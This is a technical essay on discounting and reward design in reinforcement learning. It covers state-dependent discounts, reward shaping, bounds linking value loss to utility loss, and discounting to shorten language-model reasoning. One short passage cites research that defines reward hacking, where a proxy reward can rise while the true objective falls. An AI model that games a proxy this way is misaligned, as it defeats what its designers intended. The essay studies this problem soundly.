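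The constant gap has a simple source. One step of delay costs 10 on either path, since it lowers the utility from 80 to 70 in the middle and from 70 to 60 on the high path. An agent that never leaves pays this cost at every step, and with a fixed γ the total is 10/(1 − γ) on both paths:

V(stay in the middle) = 80 − 10/(1 − γ)

V(stay high) = 70 − 10/(1 − γ)

With the designer's own multipliers, the repeated penalty instead totals 20 on the high path (multiplier 0.5), leaving 50, and 80 in the middle (multiplier 0.875), leaving 0.

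No agent has to choose between these two plans, because they start in different places, but the same error affects a choice that an agent on the high path does face. It can stay high forever, or jump to the middle and get stuck there. With Pitis's multipliers, jumping has a utility of −2, far below the 50 for staying high. In the optimising MDP at γ = 0.9, jumping has a value of −2 + 0.9·(−20) = −20, which is higher than the −30 for staying high. The gap is again 10 at every γ, because the penalty for delay starts one step later for an agent that jumps first. Training that compares the two plans by value would therefore push an imperfect agent towards the plan that the designer likes much less.

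### The parts of the reward

A standard result about changing rewards explains why the recipe gets the best policy right and the others wrong. Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, for example a bonus for moving towards a goal. A careless bonus can make it profitable for the agent to circle and collect it repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and adds

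γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

to the reward for each step. Over two steps from s₀ to s₂, the discounted additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The terms with s₁ cancel, and the same happens at every later step. If the potential is bounded, the additions sum to −Φ(s₀) over an infinite future, whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore shifts the values of all policies from a given state by the same amount and leaves their ranking from that state unchanged.

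*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misunderstanding about loops by noting that shaping can add a positive reward at every step of one. For example, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to each reward at γ = 0.9. These additions have a discounted total of 10 under every policy, so looping brings no advantage. The paper also restates the converse from 1999, that apart from rescaling the reward, no other addition based on transitions preserves the best policy in every environment.

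Pitis's reward contains a shaping term. The following derivation does not appear in his paper, but it only requires subtracting U*(s) from his formula and adding it back:

R(s,a) = [U*(s,a) − U*(s)] + [U*(s) − γ·E[U*(s′)]]

The first bracket is the *optimal advantage*, the utility that the agent loses by taking action a once instead of the best action. It is zero for the best action and never positive. The second bracket is the expected shaping term for the potential Φ = −U*. For the cliff at γ = 0.9, the two parts are:

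| Step | Optimal advantage | Shaping term | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| ML | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| MM | −10 | 8 | −2 |
| HM | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| HH | −10 | 7 | −3 |

Shaping can't change the ranking of policies from any state, so the optimal advantage alone determines that ranking in the optimising MDP. The advantage measures how much is lost by making one mistake and then behaving perfectly. It is −10 for delay on either path, and it doesn't distinguish a lifetime on the high path from a lifetime in the middle. The shaping term only shifts the values so that V* equals U* instead of 0.

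The advantage function can also serve as the reward by itself, because the best action in every state has an advantage of zero. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that this preserves the set of optimal policies for any γ. No action has a positive reward and every state offers an action with a reward of zero, so the best possible total is zero, which an agent achieves by always picking a zero-reward action. This reward is the original one after shaping with Φ = V*, a potential that Ng and colleagues had identified as especially helpful. Knox and colleagues confirmed this in 100 small grid worlds, where Q-learning, a standard algorithm, needed less experience with the true advantage than with the original reward.

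As a precaution, shaping in tasks that end usually sets the potential to zero at every terminal state. With Φ = −U*, this means choosing the zero point of the utility scale so that a finished task has a utility of 0.

### Knowing the answer in advance

To apply the recipe, the designer needs U*(s,a) for every state and action. Choosing the action with the highest utility in each state then already gives the best policy, so an agent has nothing left to learn. Theorem 6 is therefore an existence result. Pitis likewise concludes from it that every behaviour consistent with his axioms has some reward that explains it. Ng and Russell's set of rewards for observed behaviour had already implied this.

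A rough guess at the optimal values can still be useful. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, consider a designer who already has an ordinary MDP but wants to train with a lower discount factor, because long horizons make learning slow. If the original discount factor is γ₀ and the new one is γ, they replace the reward r with

r(s,a) + (γ₀ − γ)·E[h(s′)]

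where h is a guess at the optimal value. If the guess is perfect, this is Pitis's formula with the original V* as the utility. Take the machine again, whose optimal policy switched from gentle to hard running when γ fell from 0.9 to 0.5. With the correction, the rewards at γ = 0.5 become 30 for a gentle run, 31 for a hard run and 20 for a repair. Gentle running is worth 60, as before, and one hard run followed by gentle running is worth 58.5, also as before.

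Cheng and colleagues tested imperfect guesses in a row of ten positions where the best policy always goes right. Halving the discount factor without correction produced a short-sighted policy. Using the values of an agent that moves at random as the guess restored the best policy, because those values follow the same trend along the row as the optimal ones. Using the short-sighted policy's values as the guess did not restore it.

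They also derive a worst-case bound. If h is within ε of V* everywhere, apart from a constant shift, the policy found with the correction loses at most ε·(1 − γ)²/(1 − γ₀)² of value in the original problem. For the change from 0.9 to 0.5, that is 25 times the error in the guess. This is a weak guarantee, although the row of ten positions shows that a guess with the right trend can be enough. In their five simulated robot-control tasks, the method generally sped up learning, though the gain was small on one task. With ordinary shaping, the same learning algorithm performed worse than with the original reward, which they attribute partly to the algorithm's sensitivity to the scale of rewards.

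A reward from the recipe is also tied to one environment, because U* depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose an engineer improves the machine so that a hard run breaks it only one time in four. Under the original rewards with γ = 0.9, one hard run is now worth 60.75, more than gentle running. Under the corrected rewards with γ = 0.5, it is worth 59.75, so the agent keeps running the machine gently unless the designer recomputes the rewards.

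### Auditing a proposed reward

The recipe is more practical for checking a reward that someone has already proposed. A designer can often build a model of the task with few enough states to judge every U*(s,a) directly, and in the cliff example this takes only five judgments.

Suppose a colleague suggests rewarding the agent for where it is: 10 per step on the low path, 5 on the high path and 0 in the middle, with γ = 0.9. This looks sensible, since the three plans that never change paths are then worth exactly 100, 50 and 0. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give an exact test for whether a reward keeps the same optimal policies. There must be a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

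E[R(s,a,s′) + γ·Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the designer's best actions and for no others. (Skalse and colleagues also let the reward depend on the next state.) In practice, Ψ is the proposed reward's own optimal value function. Here it is 100 on the low path, 90 in the middle and 86 on the high path. Waiting one step before jumping is worth 81 in the middle and 82.4 on the high path, so both delays fall short and the proposal passes.

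The same rewards fail at γ = 0.5. From the high path, jumping at once and staying forever are both worth 10, so the test's equality holds for an action that the designer considers a mistake. When γ is below 0.5, staying on the high path is strictly better.

The audit can also compare the sizes of the losses. The designer should compare optimal advantages rather than rewards, because two rewards may look very different when they differ only by shaping. In the colleague's version at γ = 0.9, the loss from one step of delay is 9 in the middle, close to the designer's 10, but only 3.6 on the high path. An agent with noisy estimates could easily overlook a loss that small.

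By this measure the optimising MDP is better, because its advantages are exact. But the colleague's reward ranks bad plans more accurately. From the high path, it values jumping at once at 86, waiting one step at 82.4, staying forever at 50, and jumping to the middle and getting stuck at 5. This matches the designer's order, whereas the optimising MDP reverses the last two. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order of policies, since practical algorithms often fail to find the best one. A designer who expects the agent to end up with one of the worse plans may therefore prefer the colleague's reward, even though it gets the value of the best policy wrong.

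## Measuring the gap for policies that are not optimal

In the optimising MDP for the cliff at γ = 0.9, staying high forever has a value of −30 and a utility of 50. Waiting on the high path for one step and then jumping has a value of 60 and a utility of 60. The value of a suboptimal plan can therefore be far from its utility or equal to it. Pitis's Theorem 7 gives the size of the error for any policy that chooses actions based only on the current state, in a problem with finitely many states. He proves it by combining four Bellman equations. The derivation below, which is not in his paper, is shorter and starts from the loss caused by a single mistake.

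### The same losses with different weights

Fix a policy π, and write a for the action it takes in state s. Let δ(s) be the utility that the agent loses by following π for one step and acting optimally afterwards:

δ(s) = U*(s) − U*(s,a)

This is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed, so it is never negative, and changing γ doesn't affect it.

R is the reward of the optimising MDP, used with γ, and ℛ is the reward from Theorem 3, used with the multiplier Γ. The two can differ widely. For a step along the high path, R is −3 when γ = 0.9, and ℛ is 25.

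For the optimising MDP, the Bellman equation and the recipe for R give

V(s) = R(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

U*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ·E[U*(s′)]

Subtract the first from the second, and R cancels. Then add δ(s) to both sides. Writing L_V(s) for the value loss U*(s) − V(s), the result is

L_V(s) = δ(s) + γ·E[L_V(s′)]

The same steps work for the designer's utilities. Theorem 3 applies both to following π throughout and to following it once before acting optimally:

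U(s) = ℛ(s,a) + Γ(s,a)·E[U(s′)]

U*(s,a) = ℛ(s,a) + Γ(s,a)·E[U*(s′)]

This time ℛ cancels, and the utility loss L_U(s) = U*(s) − U(s) satisfies

L_U(s) = δ(s) + Γ(s,a)·E[L_U(s′)]

Each reward cancels against itself, so nobody has to compare R with ℛ. Applying the two equations over and over gives

L_V = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

L_U = E[δ₀ + Γ₀δ₁ + Γ₀Γ₁δ₂ + …]

where δₜ is the one-step loss in the state that the agent reaches after t steps, and Γₜ is the multiplier on its action there. Value loss and utility loss add up the same one-step losses and differ only in how much the later ones count.

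The formula for value loss is a case of the performance difference lemma, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the discounted form, in which the difference in value between two policies is a discounted sum of one policy's advantages at the states the other visits. The formula for utility loss has the same structure, with a product of multipliers in place of each power of γ.

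On the cliff, the totals are:

| Policy | One-step losses | Value loss at γ = 0.9 | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay high forever | 10, 10, 10, … | 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 | 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 |
| Stay in the middle forever | 10, 10, 10, … | 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 | 10/(1 − 0.875) = 80 |
| Jump from high to middle, then stay there | 0, 10, 10, … | 0.9·100 = 90 | 0.9·80 = 72 |

The tenth step of delay on the high path takes 3.9 off the value but only 0.02 off the utility.

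### Recovering Theorem 7

With finitely many states, we can list the losses for all states in vectors. Let T be the matrix of transition probabilities under π, let Γ be the diagonal matrix of the multipliers on π's actions, and let I be the identity matrix. The two equations for the losses become

L_V = (I − γT)⁻¹δ

L_U = (I − ΓT)⁻¹δ

The first of these also says that δ = (I − γT)L_V. Put this into the second, and use L_V = V* − V, to get Pitis's first version of Theorem 7:

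U = U* − (I − ΓT)⁻¹(I − γT)(V* − V)

For his other version, split I − γT into (I − ΓT) + (Γ − γI)T. The first part cancels with the inverse, and since U* = V*, what remains is

U = V − (I − ΓT)⁻¹(Γ − γI)T(V* − V)

The inverse matrix equals the infinite sum I + ΓT + (ΓT)² + …, so its entry for a pair of states is the total weight of all visits to one state when the agent starts in the other. An agent that stays on the high path forever visits it infinitely often, but with a multiplier of 0.5 those visits have a total weight of 2. On the middle path, the total is 8. At γ = 0.9, it is 10 on either path. Multiplying these totals by the loss of 10 a step gives the values in the table.

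Pitis calls this matrix a generalised successor representation, after the one Dayan introduced in 1993 for fixed discounts. He suggests that people may find it easier to state these total weights than Γ itself, which depends on how long a step is and is very sensitive near 1. For example, raising a constant multiplier from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the weight of an endless stream by more than 10%. But each policy has its own matrix, so a designer with five candidate agents would have to state five matrices.

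If the policy picks its actions at random, the product of the multiplier and the transition probability has to be averaged over the actions. In *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, White (2017) defines the matrix's entry for s and s′ as the sum, over all actions, of the probability of the action, times the probability that it leads to s′, times the discount on that step. Suppose an agent on the high path tosses a fair coin to decide whether to jump. The entry for staying high is ½·0.5 = 0.25, and the entry for reaching the middle is ½·0.9 = 0.45. Averaging the multipliers first would wrongly give ½·0.7 = 0.35 for both.

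### Why the inverse exists

The sum for utility loss must converge, which isn't obvious if some multipliers exceed 1. Horizon continuity guarantees convergence because the first n terms add up to the loss from following π for n steps and then acting optimally.

Writing the sum as a matrix inverse also requires every entry of (ΓT)ⁿ to shrink to zero as n grows, which Pitis proves in Theorem 4. He compares following π forever with following π for n steps and then switching to another plan Ω. The difference in utility is (ΓT)ⁿ times the utility difference between following Ω and following π from the start, and by horizon continuity it goes to zero. If the starting differences for all possible plans span the whole space, so that any vector is a combination of them, then (ΓT)ⁿ must also go to zero.

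Pitis assumes that the plans' utilities span the space and infers that the differences between them do too. The cliff is a counterexample. Three plans have utilities (70, 80, 100), (60, 80, 100) and (50, 0, 100) on the high, middle and low paths, respectively. These vectors span all three dimensions, but each ends in 100 because an agent on the low path has only one possible future. Every difference between them therefore ends in 0, so the differences span only two dimensions.

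The theorem's conclusion can fail for the same reason. A reward of −10 and a multiplier of 1.1 fit the low path as well as Pitis's numbers do, since −10 + 1.1·100 = 100, but then the powers of ΓT grow without limit. A reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1 also fit, but then I − ΓT has no inverse.

The designer can easily fix this problem by setting Γ below 1 in states where all plans have the same utility, as Pitis does with 0.9 for the low path. This doesn't affect the utility loss, because the choice of plan makes no difference to utility in those states. In the remaining states, the differences between plans must still span the space for Pitis's argument to work.

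White proves the same property, assuming instead that no discount exceeds 1, that the policy sometimes takes a step with a discount below 1, and that it has a unique long-run distribution over states. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (Stachurski and Zhang, 2019) allows discounts above 1 under a condition called eventual discounting. For some number of steps n, the expected product of the first n discounts must be below 1 from every starting state. The theory assumes the agent does not control the discounts, which is effectively true once we fix a policy.

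The stumbling walker, whose multiplier on the high path is 1.2, passes this test. Starting on the high path, the expected product is 1.2 after one step and 1.26 after two, then falls to 0.93 after seven. Starting on either of the other two paths, it is below 1 from the first step onward.

### When the value is too high or too low

Pitis's second version of the theorem also gives the direction of the error:

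V − U = (I − ΓT)⁻¹(Γ − γI)T(V* − V)

Only Γ − γI can have negative entries, so V never exceeds U if γ is at least as large as every multiplier that the policy uses. For example, a policy with a value of 40 then has a utility of at least 40. The cliff meets this condition at γ = 0.9, where the value is 80 below the utility for staying high and 20 below it for staying in the middle.

If a multiplier exceeds γ and losses remain after that step, the value can be too high. At γ = 0.5, staying in the middle forever has a value of 60, although the designer gives it a utility of 0.

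Raising γ never increases the value of an imperfect policy in the optimising MDP, because the one-step losses stay the same while later ones get more weight. Setting γ equal to the largest multiplier therefore gives the highest floor that this argument guarantees. Pitis points out that there is no such guarantee when a multiplier can exceed 1, because γ must stay below 1.

For example, suppose that after slipping, the stumbling walker mistakenly delays the jump to the low path with a probability of one in ten at each step. From the high path, this lowers the utility by 1.64. It lowers the value by less than 1.12 at every γ, so the value is always too high by more than 0.5.

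We can also say exactly when there is no gap. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) contains a general form of the performance difference lemma, which compares a policy's value with any list of numbers, one for each state. Applying the lemma to the designer's utilities for π gives

V(s) − U(s) = E[(Γ₀ − γ)·L_U(s₁) + γ(Γ₁ − γ)·L_U(s₂) + …]

where s₁ is the state after one step, s₂ the state after two, and so on. Each term is the difference between a multiplier and γ, times the utility loss that remains after that step. For a policy without randomness, value therefore equals utility in every state if and only if, wherever Γ differs from γ, no loss remains in any state that can come next. (For a single starting state, positive and negative terms may also cancel.)

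This explains why the optimising MDP gives the correct value for waiting one step and then jumping. The multiplier on the wait is 0.5 rather than 0.9, but the wrong multiplier would only affect the loss from later mistakes, and the agent makes none. An agent that stays in the middle forever keeps making mistakes, and its value is correct only at γ = 0.875, the multiplier on that path.

### How much utility a small value loss can hide

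Suppose training has brought an agent close to the optimal value. Let ε be its largest value loss in any state it can reach. Since a state's value loss includes the one-step loss there, no one-step loss exceeds ε. If the largest multiplier Γmax is below 1, the utility loss is therefore at most

ε·(1 + Γmax + Γmax² + …) = ε/(1 − Γmax)

A value loss of zero thus implies a utility loss of zero, and a tiny value loss implies a limited utility loss. But the limit can be very loose, as two agents at γ = 0.9 show:

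| Agent | Value loss | Utility loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 1 a step where Γ = 0.999 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Loses 2 a step where Γ = 0.5 | 20 | 4 | 40 |

The bound is ten times too large in both rows because it treats the whole value loss as if the agent lost it again at every step. Theorem 7's second version gives a tighter limit. If Γmax is at least γ, the utility loss is at most

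ε·(1 − γ)/(1 − Γmax)

and if Γmax is below γ, it is at most ε. These limits are 1,000 and 20 for the two agents, so the first is exact.

ε should be taken over all the states the agent can reach, not just its starting state. Suppose an agent makes its only mistake after 100 steps, and the mistake reduces its reward by 1,000. With γ = 0.9 and multipliers of 0.999, its value loss at the start is about 0.03, while its utility loss is about 905.

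The largest multiplier may also be too pessimistic a measure if the agent rarely encounters it. White derives a comparable factor for a different problem, how much the error of an approximate value function can exceed the smallest error that the approximation allows. Her figures for a random policy in a simulated taxi task imply a factor of about 91. The factor falls to about 10 after she adds terminations within five steps on every path from 10% of the states. She describes the underlying numbers (0.989 and 0.898) as similar, but the factors differ greatly because each is 1/(1 − x), where x is the underlying number.

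For a finite model, one can avoid Γmax by computing the total weight on all future steps, N(s) = 1 + Γ(s,a)·E[N(s′)]. The utility loss is then at most the largest one-step loss times the largest N. This bound holds even if some multipliers exceed 1, as long as the sums converge. For the stumbling walker, N is 17.5 on the high path and 10 on the others, so if each one-step loss is at most 1, the total loss is at most 17.5.

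### Why a higher value can mean a lower utility

The two agents in the last table could be the same agent at different stages of training. At first it loses 2 per step where the multiplier is 0.5. Later it has fixed that flaw but acquired another, which loses 1 per step where the multiplier is 0.999. Its value loss has fallen from 20 to 10 while its utility loss has risen from 4 to 1,000, so a designer who watches only the value would think training was going well.

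Pitis warns that the relation between value loss and utility loss isn't monotonic and that preferences over suboptimal prospects "may very well be reversed". He nevertheless takes Theorem 7 as support for the hypothesis that agents closer to the optimal value tend to be better off. That reading is a little generous, because the utility loss is a different linear function of the value loss for each policy. The theorem limits the utility loss but doesn't establish any tendency across policies.

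Even near the optimum, the order of two agents can be wrong. Take two agents that start on the high path of the cliff:

- Agent A delays there with a probability of 10% at each step and never delays in the middle.
- Agent B jumps to the middle at once and then delays there with a probability of 10.9% at each step.

At γ = 0.9, A has a value loss of 1.099 and B has 1.088, so B looks better. But A is better, because its utility loss is 1.053 and B's is 1.084. Choosing B loses only 0.03 in utility. On the cliff at this γ, two agents whose value losses never exceed ε can't differ by more than ε in utility. Near the optimum, value may still rank two agents in the wrong order, but choosing the wrong one loses little utility.

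A similar result holds for two reward functions that share a discount factor. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition of a hackable pair, in which switching policies can raise the expected return under one reward and lower it under the other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that, apart from trivial cases, every pair is hackable when all policies are available. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy, the reward that the agent maximises, doesn't rule out hackable pairs.

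*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this standard is too strict, because only a rescaled copy of the true reward meets it. It proposes judging a proxy by whether the true reward falls below some threshold. The bounds above can also be used to keep the utility loss within a threshold. If the designer can tolerate a utility loss of 5 and no multiplier exceeds γ = 0.9, keeping the value loss below 5 everywhere is enough. If multipliers go up to 0.999, the value loss has to stay below 0.05.

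Many agents will never get that close, and perhaps none will if Pitis is right about the complexity of general-purpose objectives. For these agents, the bound may allow almost any utility, so the designer has to compute the utility loss itself before deciding which agent is better.

### Checking a small model

For a model with few enough states, the check requires only the designer's judgments and some linear algebra:

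1. Write down the transition probabilities and U*(s,a) for every state and action. Subtract each U*(s,a) from the highest one in the same state to get the one-step loss of each action.
2. Find each multiplier Γ(s,a) by asking how much of the gap between two later plans remains one step earlier. If all later plans are equally good, choose a number below 1.
3. For each candidate policy, average the one-step losses over its actions to get δ(s). Build the matrix T of transition probabilities and the matrix W, whose entries also include the multipliers, as in White's definition. (If a discount depends on the next state too, as Sargent and Stachurski allow, include it in the same way.)
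4. Check that the powers of W shrink to zero. If they don't, look for a free multiplier of 1 or more, or a mistake in the judgments.
5. Solve L_V = δ + γT·L_V and L_U = δ + W·L_U.
6. Rank the policies by both losses from each state where the agent may start. If the rankings disagree, compute (Γ − γ)·E[L_V(s′)] for the steps involved, to find where the error arises.

Try this on an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step on the high and middle paths to decide whether to jump. Half of its steps there are delays, so δ is 5 on both paths and 0 on the low path. At γ = 0.9 the equations for the middle path are

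L_V = 5 + 0.45·L_V

L_U = 5 + 0.4375·L_U

which give about 9.1 and 8.9. On the high path, the agent either stays or moves to the middle, so

L_V = 5 + 0.45·L_V + 0.45·9.1

L_U = 5 + 0.25·L_U + 0.45·8.9

and the losses are about 16.5 and 12. From the high path, the coin-tossing agent is therefore better by both measures than one that stays high forever (100 and 20) or one that jumps and gets stuck in the middle (90 and 72). Those other two agents are in the wrong order by value.

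Step 6 shows that the reversal comes from the high path. Each time step there contributes (0.5 − 0.9)·100 = −40 to the error, compared with (0.875 − 0.9)·100 = −2.5 for a time step in the middle. The designer should therefore recheck the multiplier of 0.5. With the other judgments unchanged, getting stuck in the middle would be the better of the two plans only if the multiplier exceeded 0.861, and staying high forever would then have a utility below −2 instead of 50.

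## Choosing the discount the agent is trained with

The check at the end of the previous section shows how much harm a given γ does. A designer can also change the discount, most easily by keeping the rewards and choosing another constant. Setting a separate discount for each transition takes more work but can match the designer's preferences exactly.

### How close to 1 is close enough

Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 1 after one step and a reward of 2 after ten. A designer who doesn't discount wants the agent to wait for the 2. The agent compares γ with 2γ¹⁰, so it waits only if γ⁹ is greater than ½, that is, if γ is greater than about 0.926. At γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth 0.70 and the earlier one 0.90, so the agent takes the 1.

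The choice stays the same for every γ between 0.926 and 1. A policy that is optimal for every γ from some point up to 1 is called *Blackwell optimal*, after David Blackwell, who introduced the idea in 1962. Grand-Clément and Petrik introduced the *Blackwell discount factor* in 2023. It is the point above which the set of optimal policies stays the same, which is 0.926 in the example.

For the machine that an operator can run gently or hard, one hard run followed by gentle running loses 5γ − 3, so the Blackwell discount factor is 0.6. For the colleague's rewards on the cliff (10 per step on the low path, 5 on the high path and 0 in the middle), the factor is 0.5.

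The threshold rises when the delay is longer or the gain from waiting is smaller. If the larger reward arrives D steps after the smaller one, the threshold is (smaller/larger)^(1/D). If a reward of 2 arrives after a hundred steps instead of ten, γ must be above 0.993. If the larger reward is only 1.01 and arrives after ten steps, γ must be above 0.9989, although a designer would hardly care about the wrong choice in that case.

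*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the threshold is below 1 if the task has a maximum length and there are finitely many policies. In such a task, the difference in value between two policies is a polynomial in γ. It can change sign only finitely many times, so after the last change the order of the two policies stays the same as γ rises towards 1. An agent that has to handle many tasks needs a γ above the highest of their thresholds.

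A γ above the threshold makes the agent agree with a designer who adds up the given rewards without discounting or, in a task that never ends, compares the average reward per step. It doesn't help a designer whose multipliers vary. In Pitis's cliff example, the rewards he paired with his multipliers give 25 for each step on the high path, more than for any other step. With those rewards and any constant γ, the optimal policy is to stay high forever. At γ = 0.9 that policy has a value of 250, but the designer gave it a utility of 50 and wants the agent to jump.

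The effect of γ also depends on how the starting states are weighted. White notes that maximising a policy's value averaged over the states it visits in the long run is equivalent to maximising average reward. This averaged value is the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ, so γ doesn't affect how policies rank. At γ = 0.5, hard running has a higher value than gentle running from the working state, 12.8 against 12. But a machine that always runs hard is broken a third of the time, so its average value over the states it visits is 9.3, against 12 for gentle running.

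### Shorter reasoning in language models

Sometimes the designer wants the agent to reach its reward quickly. Reasoning language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each token (a word or part of a word) takes time and costs money. Ayoub and colleagues trained such models on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, multiplied by γ once for each reasoning token.

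Suppose a model can use a careful method that takes 200 tokens and is right 90% of the time, or a quick one that takes 100 tokens and is right 80% of the time. The careful method has the higher value only if 0.9·γ²⁰⁰ exceeds 0.8·γ¹⁰⁰, which requires γ to be above 0.9988. At γ = 0.99, the quick method has more than twice the value of the careful one. A third method that was also right 90% of the time but took only 150 tokens would have a higher value than the careful one at every γ below 1.

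Ayoub and colleagues derive this order of priorities from an approximation. If a policy answers correctly with probability p, and its successful attempts take L steps on average, its value for γ close to 1 is roughly

p·[1 − (1 − γ)·(L − 1)]

As γ approaches 1, the length term shrinks, so policies are ranked by accuracy first and by length only when their accuracy is equal. Every Blackwell optimal policy provably has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful attempts.

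In practice they found γ by trial. For each model and dataset they kept the settings whose training accuracy was at least as high as without discounting, and then picked the one with the shortest responses. They tested two models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the harder MATH set:

| Test | Model | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
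|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |

The selection method guarantees equal accuracy during training but not in these tests, so the result is still informative. Two larger models gave responses that were 14–43% shorter on four other sets of problems. Each became more accurate on three sets and slightly less accurate on the fourth.

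When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5–1%, because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also had to limit how fast the model changed, since discounting could teach it to stop early and forget how to reason. They adjusted the number of attempts where shorter responses, which provide less text to learn from, would have made the comparison unfair.

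Here γ partly reflects a real preference, because the designer wants shorter answers, but only up to a point. On a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ kept shortening responses even where accuracy fell.

### When success can end an episode early

Other designers care only about the probability of success. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, study games in which each agent has a goal such as reaching a target without colliding. An agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of the episode if it has met its goal.

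If every episode lasts exactly H steps, discounting multiplies every policy's probability of success by γᴴ and leaves the ranking alone. If an episode can end early, earlier successes count for more. The value is then still at most the probability of success and at least γᴴ times that probability. To keep the difference within ξ for every policy, it is enough to choose

γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H)

For episodes of up to 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.05, γ must be at least about 0.9995. For 1,000 steps, it must be at least about 0.99995. The common value of 0.99 allows a difference of up to 0.63 over 100 steps.

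The bound also limits errors in ranking policies. If policy A's probability of success exceeds policy B's by more than ξ, A's value is greater than B's probability of success, which is at least as large as B's value. So the agent can only misrank policies whose probabilities of success are within ξ of each other.

This bound is stricter than necessary in most cases. For the careful and quick methods above, with ξ = 0.1 and H = 200, it requires γ to be at least 0.9995, although 0.9989 would do. But the designer only needs to know the maximum length of an episode to use it, whereas the exact threshold depends on the policies. Adalat and colleagues point out that a designer who wants the agent to maximise exactly the probability of success can set γ to 1, because the return stays finite when episodes end.

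### Failures that lie far in the future

A common rule of thumb is to compare delays with 1/(1 − γ), the total weight of all future steps, often called the effective horizon. This horizon is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026) use the rule in *Planning or Learning* to explain why an agent let industrial bearings fail.

The simulation had six bearings that wear out after 515 to 2,803 steps, and one crew that could service one bearing per step. Over an episode of 8,000 steps, the penalty was 1 per step for each running bearing, 25 for each service, and between 100 and 10,000 for each failure, depending on the experiment. A planner that rejected any schedule with a failure in the next 20 steps had no failures. Deep Q-learning (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, let all six bearings fail at every failure penalty up to 5,000, and still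 averaged 5.7 failures at a penalty of 10,000. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered that average to 5.3 and left DQN's other failure counts unchanged.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the failures lie so far beyond the effective horizon that the agent assigns almost no value to preventing them, even at γ = 0.999. They call this a "plausible heuristic explanation" and list other possible causes: the scale of the rewards, the exploration schedule, errors in the neural network, how often the algorithm updates its target network, the past experience it has stored, and the relative sizes of the costs.

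These other causes fit the study's results better. Four of the six bearings wear out within 1,000 steps, which is the effective horizon at γ = 0.999. For penalties up to 5,000, letting every bearing fail has the lowest total cost even without discounting, because a failed bearing has no further running costs. With a penalty of 5,000, for example, the total cost is 37,534 if all the bearings fail and 49,176 under the planner. Discounting therefore isn't needed to explain DQN's behaviour in those experiments.

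At a penalty of 10,000, the planner's cost is lower by more than 18,000, and DQN does have a problem. But an agent that can see how much life a bearing has left can wait until it is about to fail, instead of deciding 500 steps in advance. Servicing the bearing then and keeping it running has a discounted cost of about 125 at γ = 0.99 and a little over 1,000 at γ = 0.999, compared with a penalty of almost 10,000. The discounted objective therefore favours prevention, and DQN failed to find a policy that scores well on it. PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, averaged only 1.2 failures with the same penalty and γ = 0.99, at least when a serviced bearing lasted exactly as long as before.

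Discounting would matter much more if the agent had to decide early. Suppose the crew had to order a part 1,000 steps before the failure, at a cost of 25. At γ = 0.99, the penalty of 10,000 would be worth 0.43 at the time of the order, so the agent wouldn't place it. At γ = 0.999, the penalty would be worth about 3,700, so the agent would place the order. The designer should therefore measure the delay to the consequence from the last chance to act, not from the start of the episode.

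### Why γ = 1 is no simple cure

Even if higher discount factors are safer, removing discounting altogether works only for some tasks. For the machine, it makes every total reward infinite. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, assume that all totals are finite, which holds for language models that get a single reward at the end of a response. They show that two things can still go wrong.

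In their first example, an agent can stay where it is forever for a total reward of 0, or leave and lose 1. If it leaves with even a tiny probability at each step, it will leave eventually, so the policy's undiscounted value is −1. The value jumps to 0 when the probability reaches zero. Discounting makes the value change smoothly, which learning methods that improve a policy in small steps rely on. At γ = 0.99, a 0.1% chance of leaving at each step gives a value of about −0.09 instead of −1.

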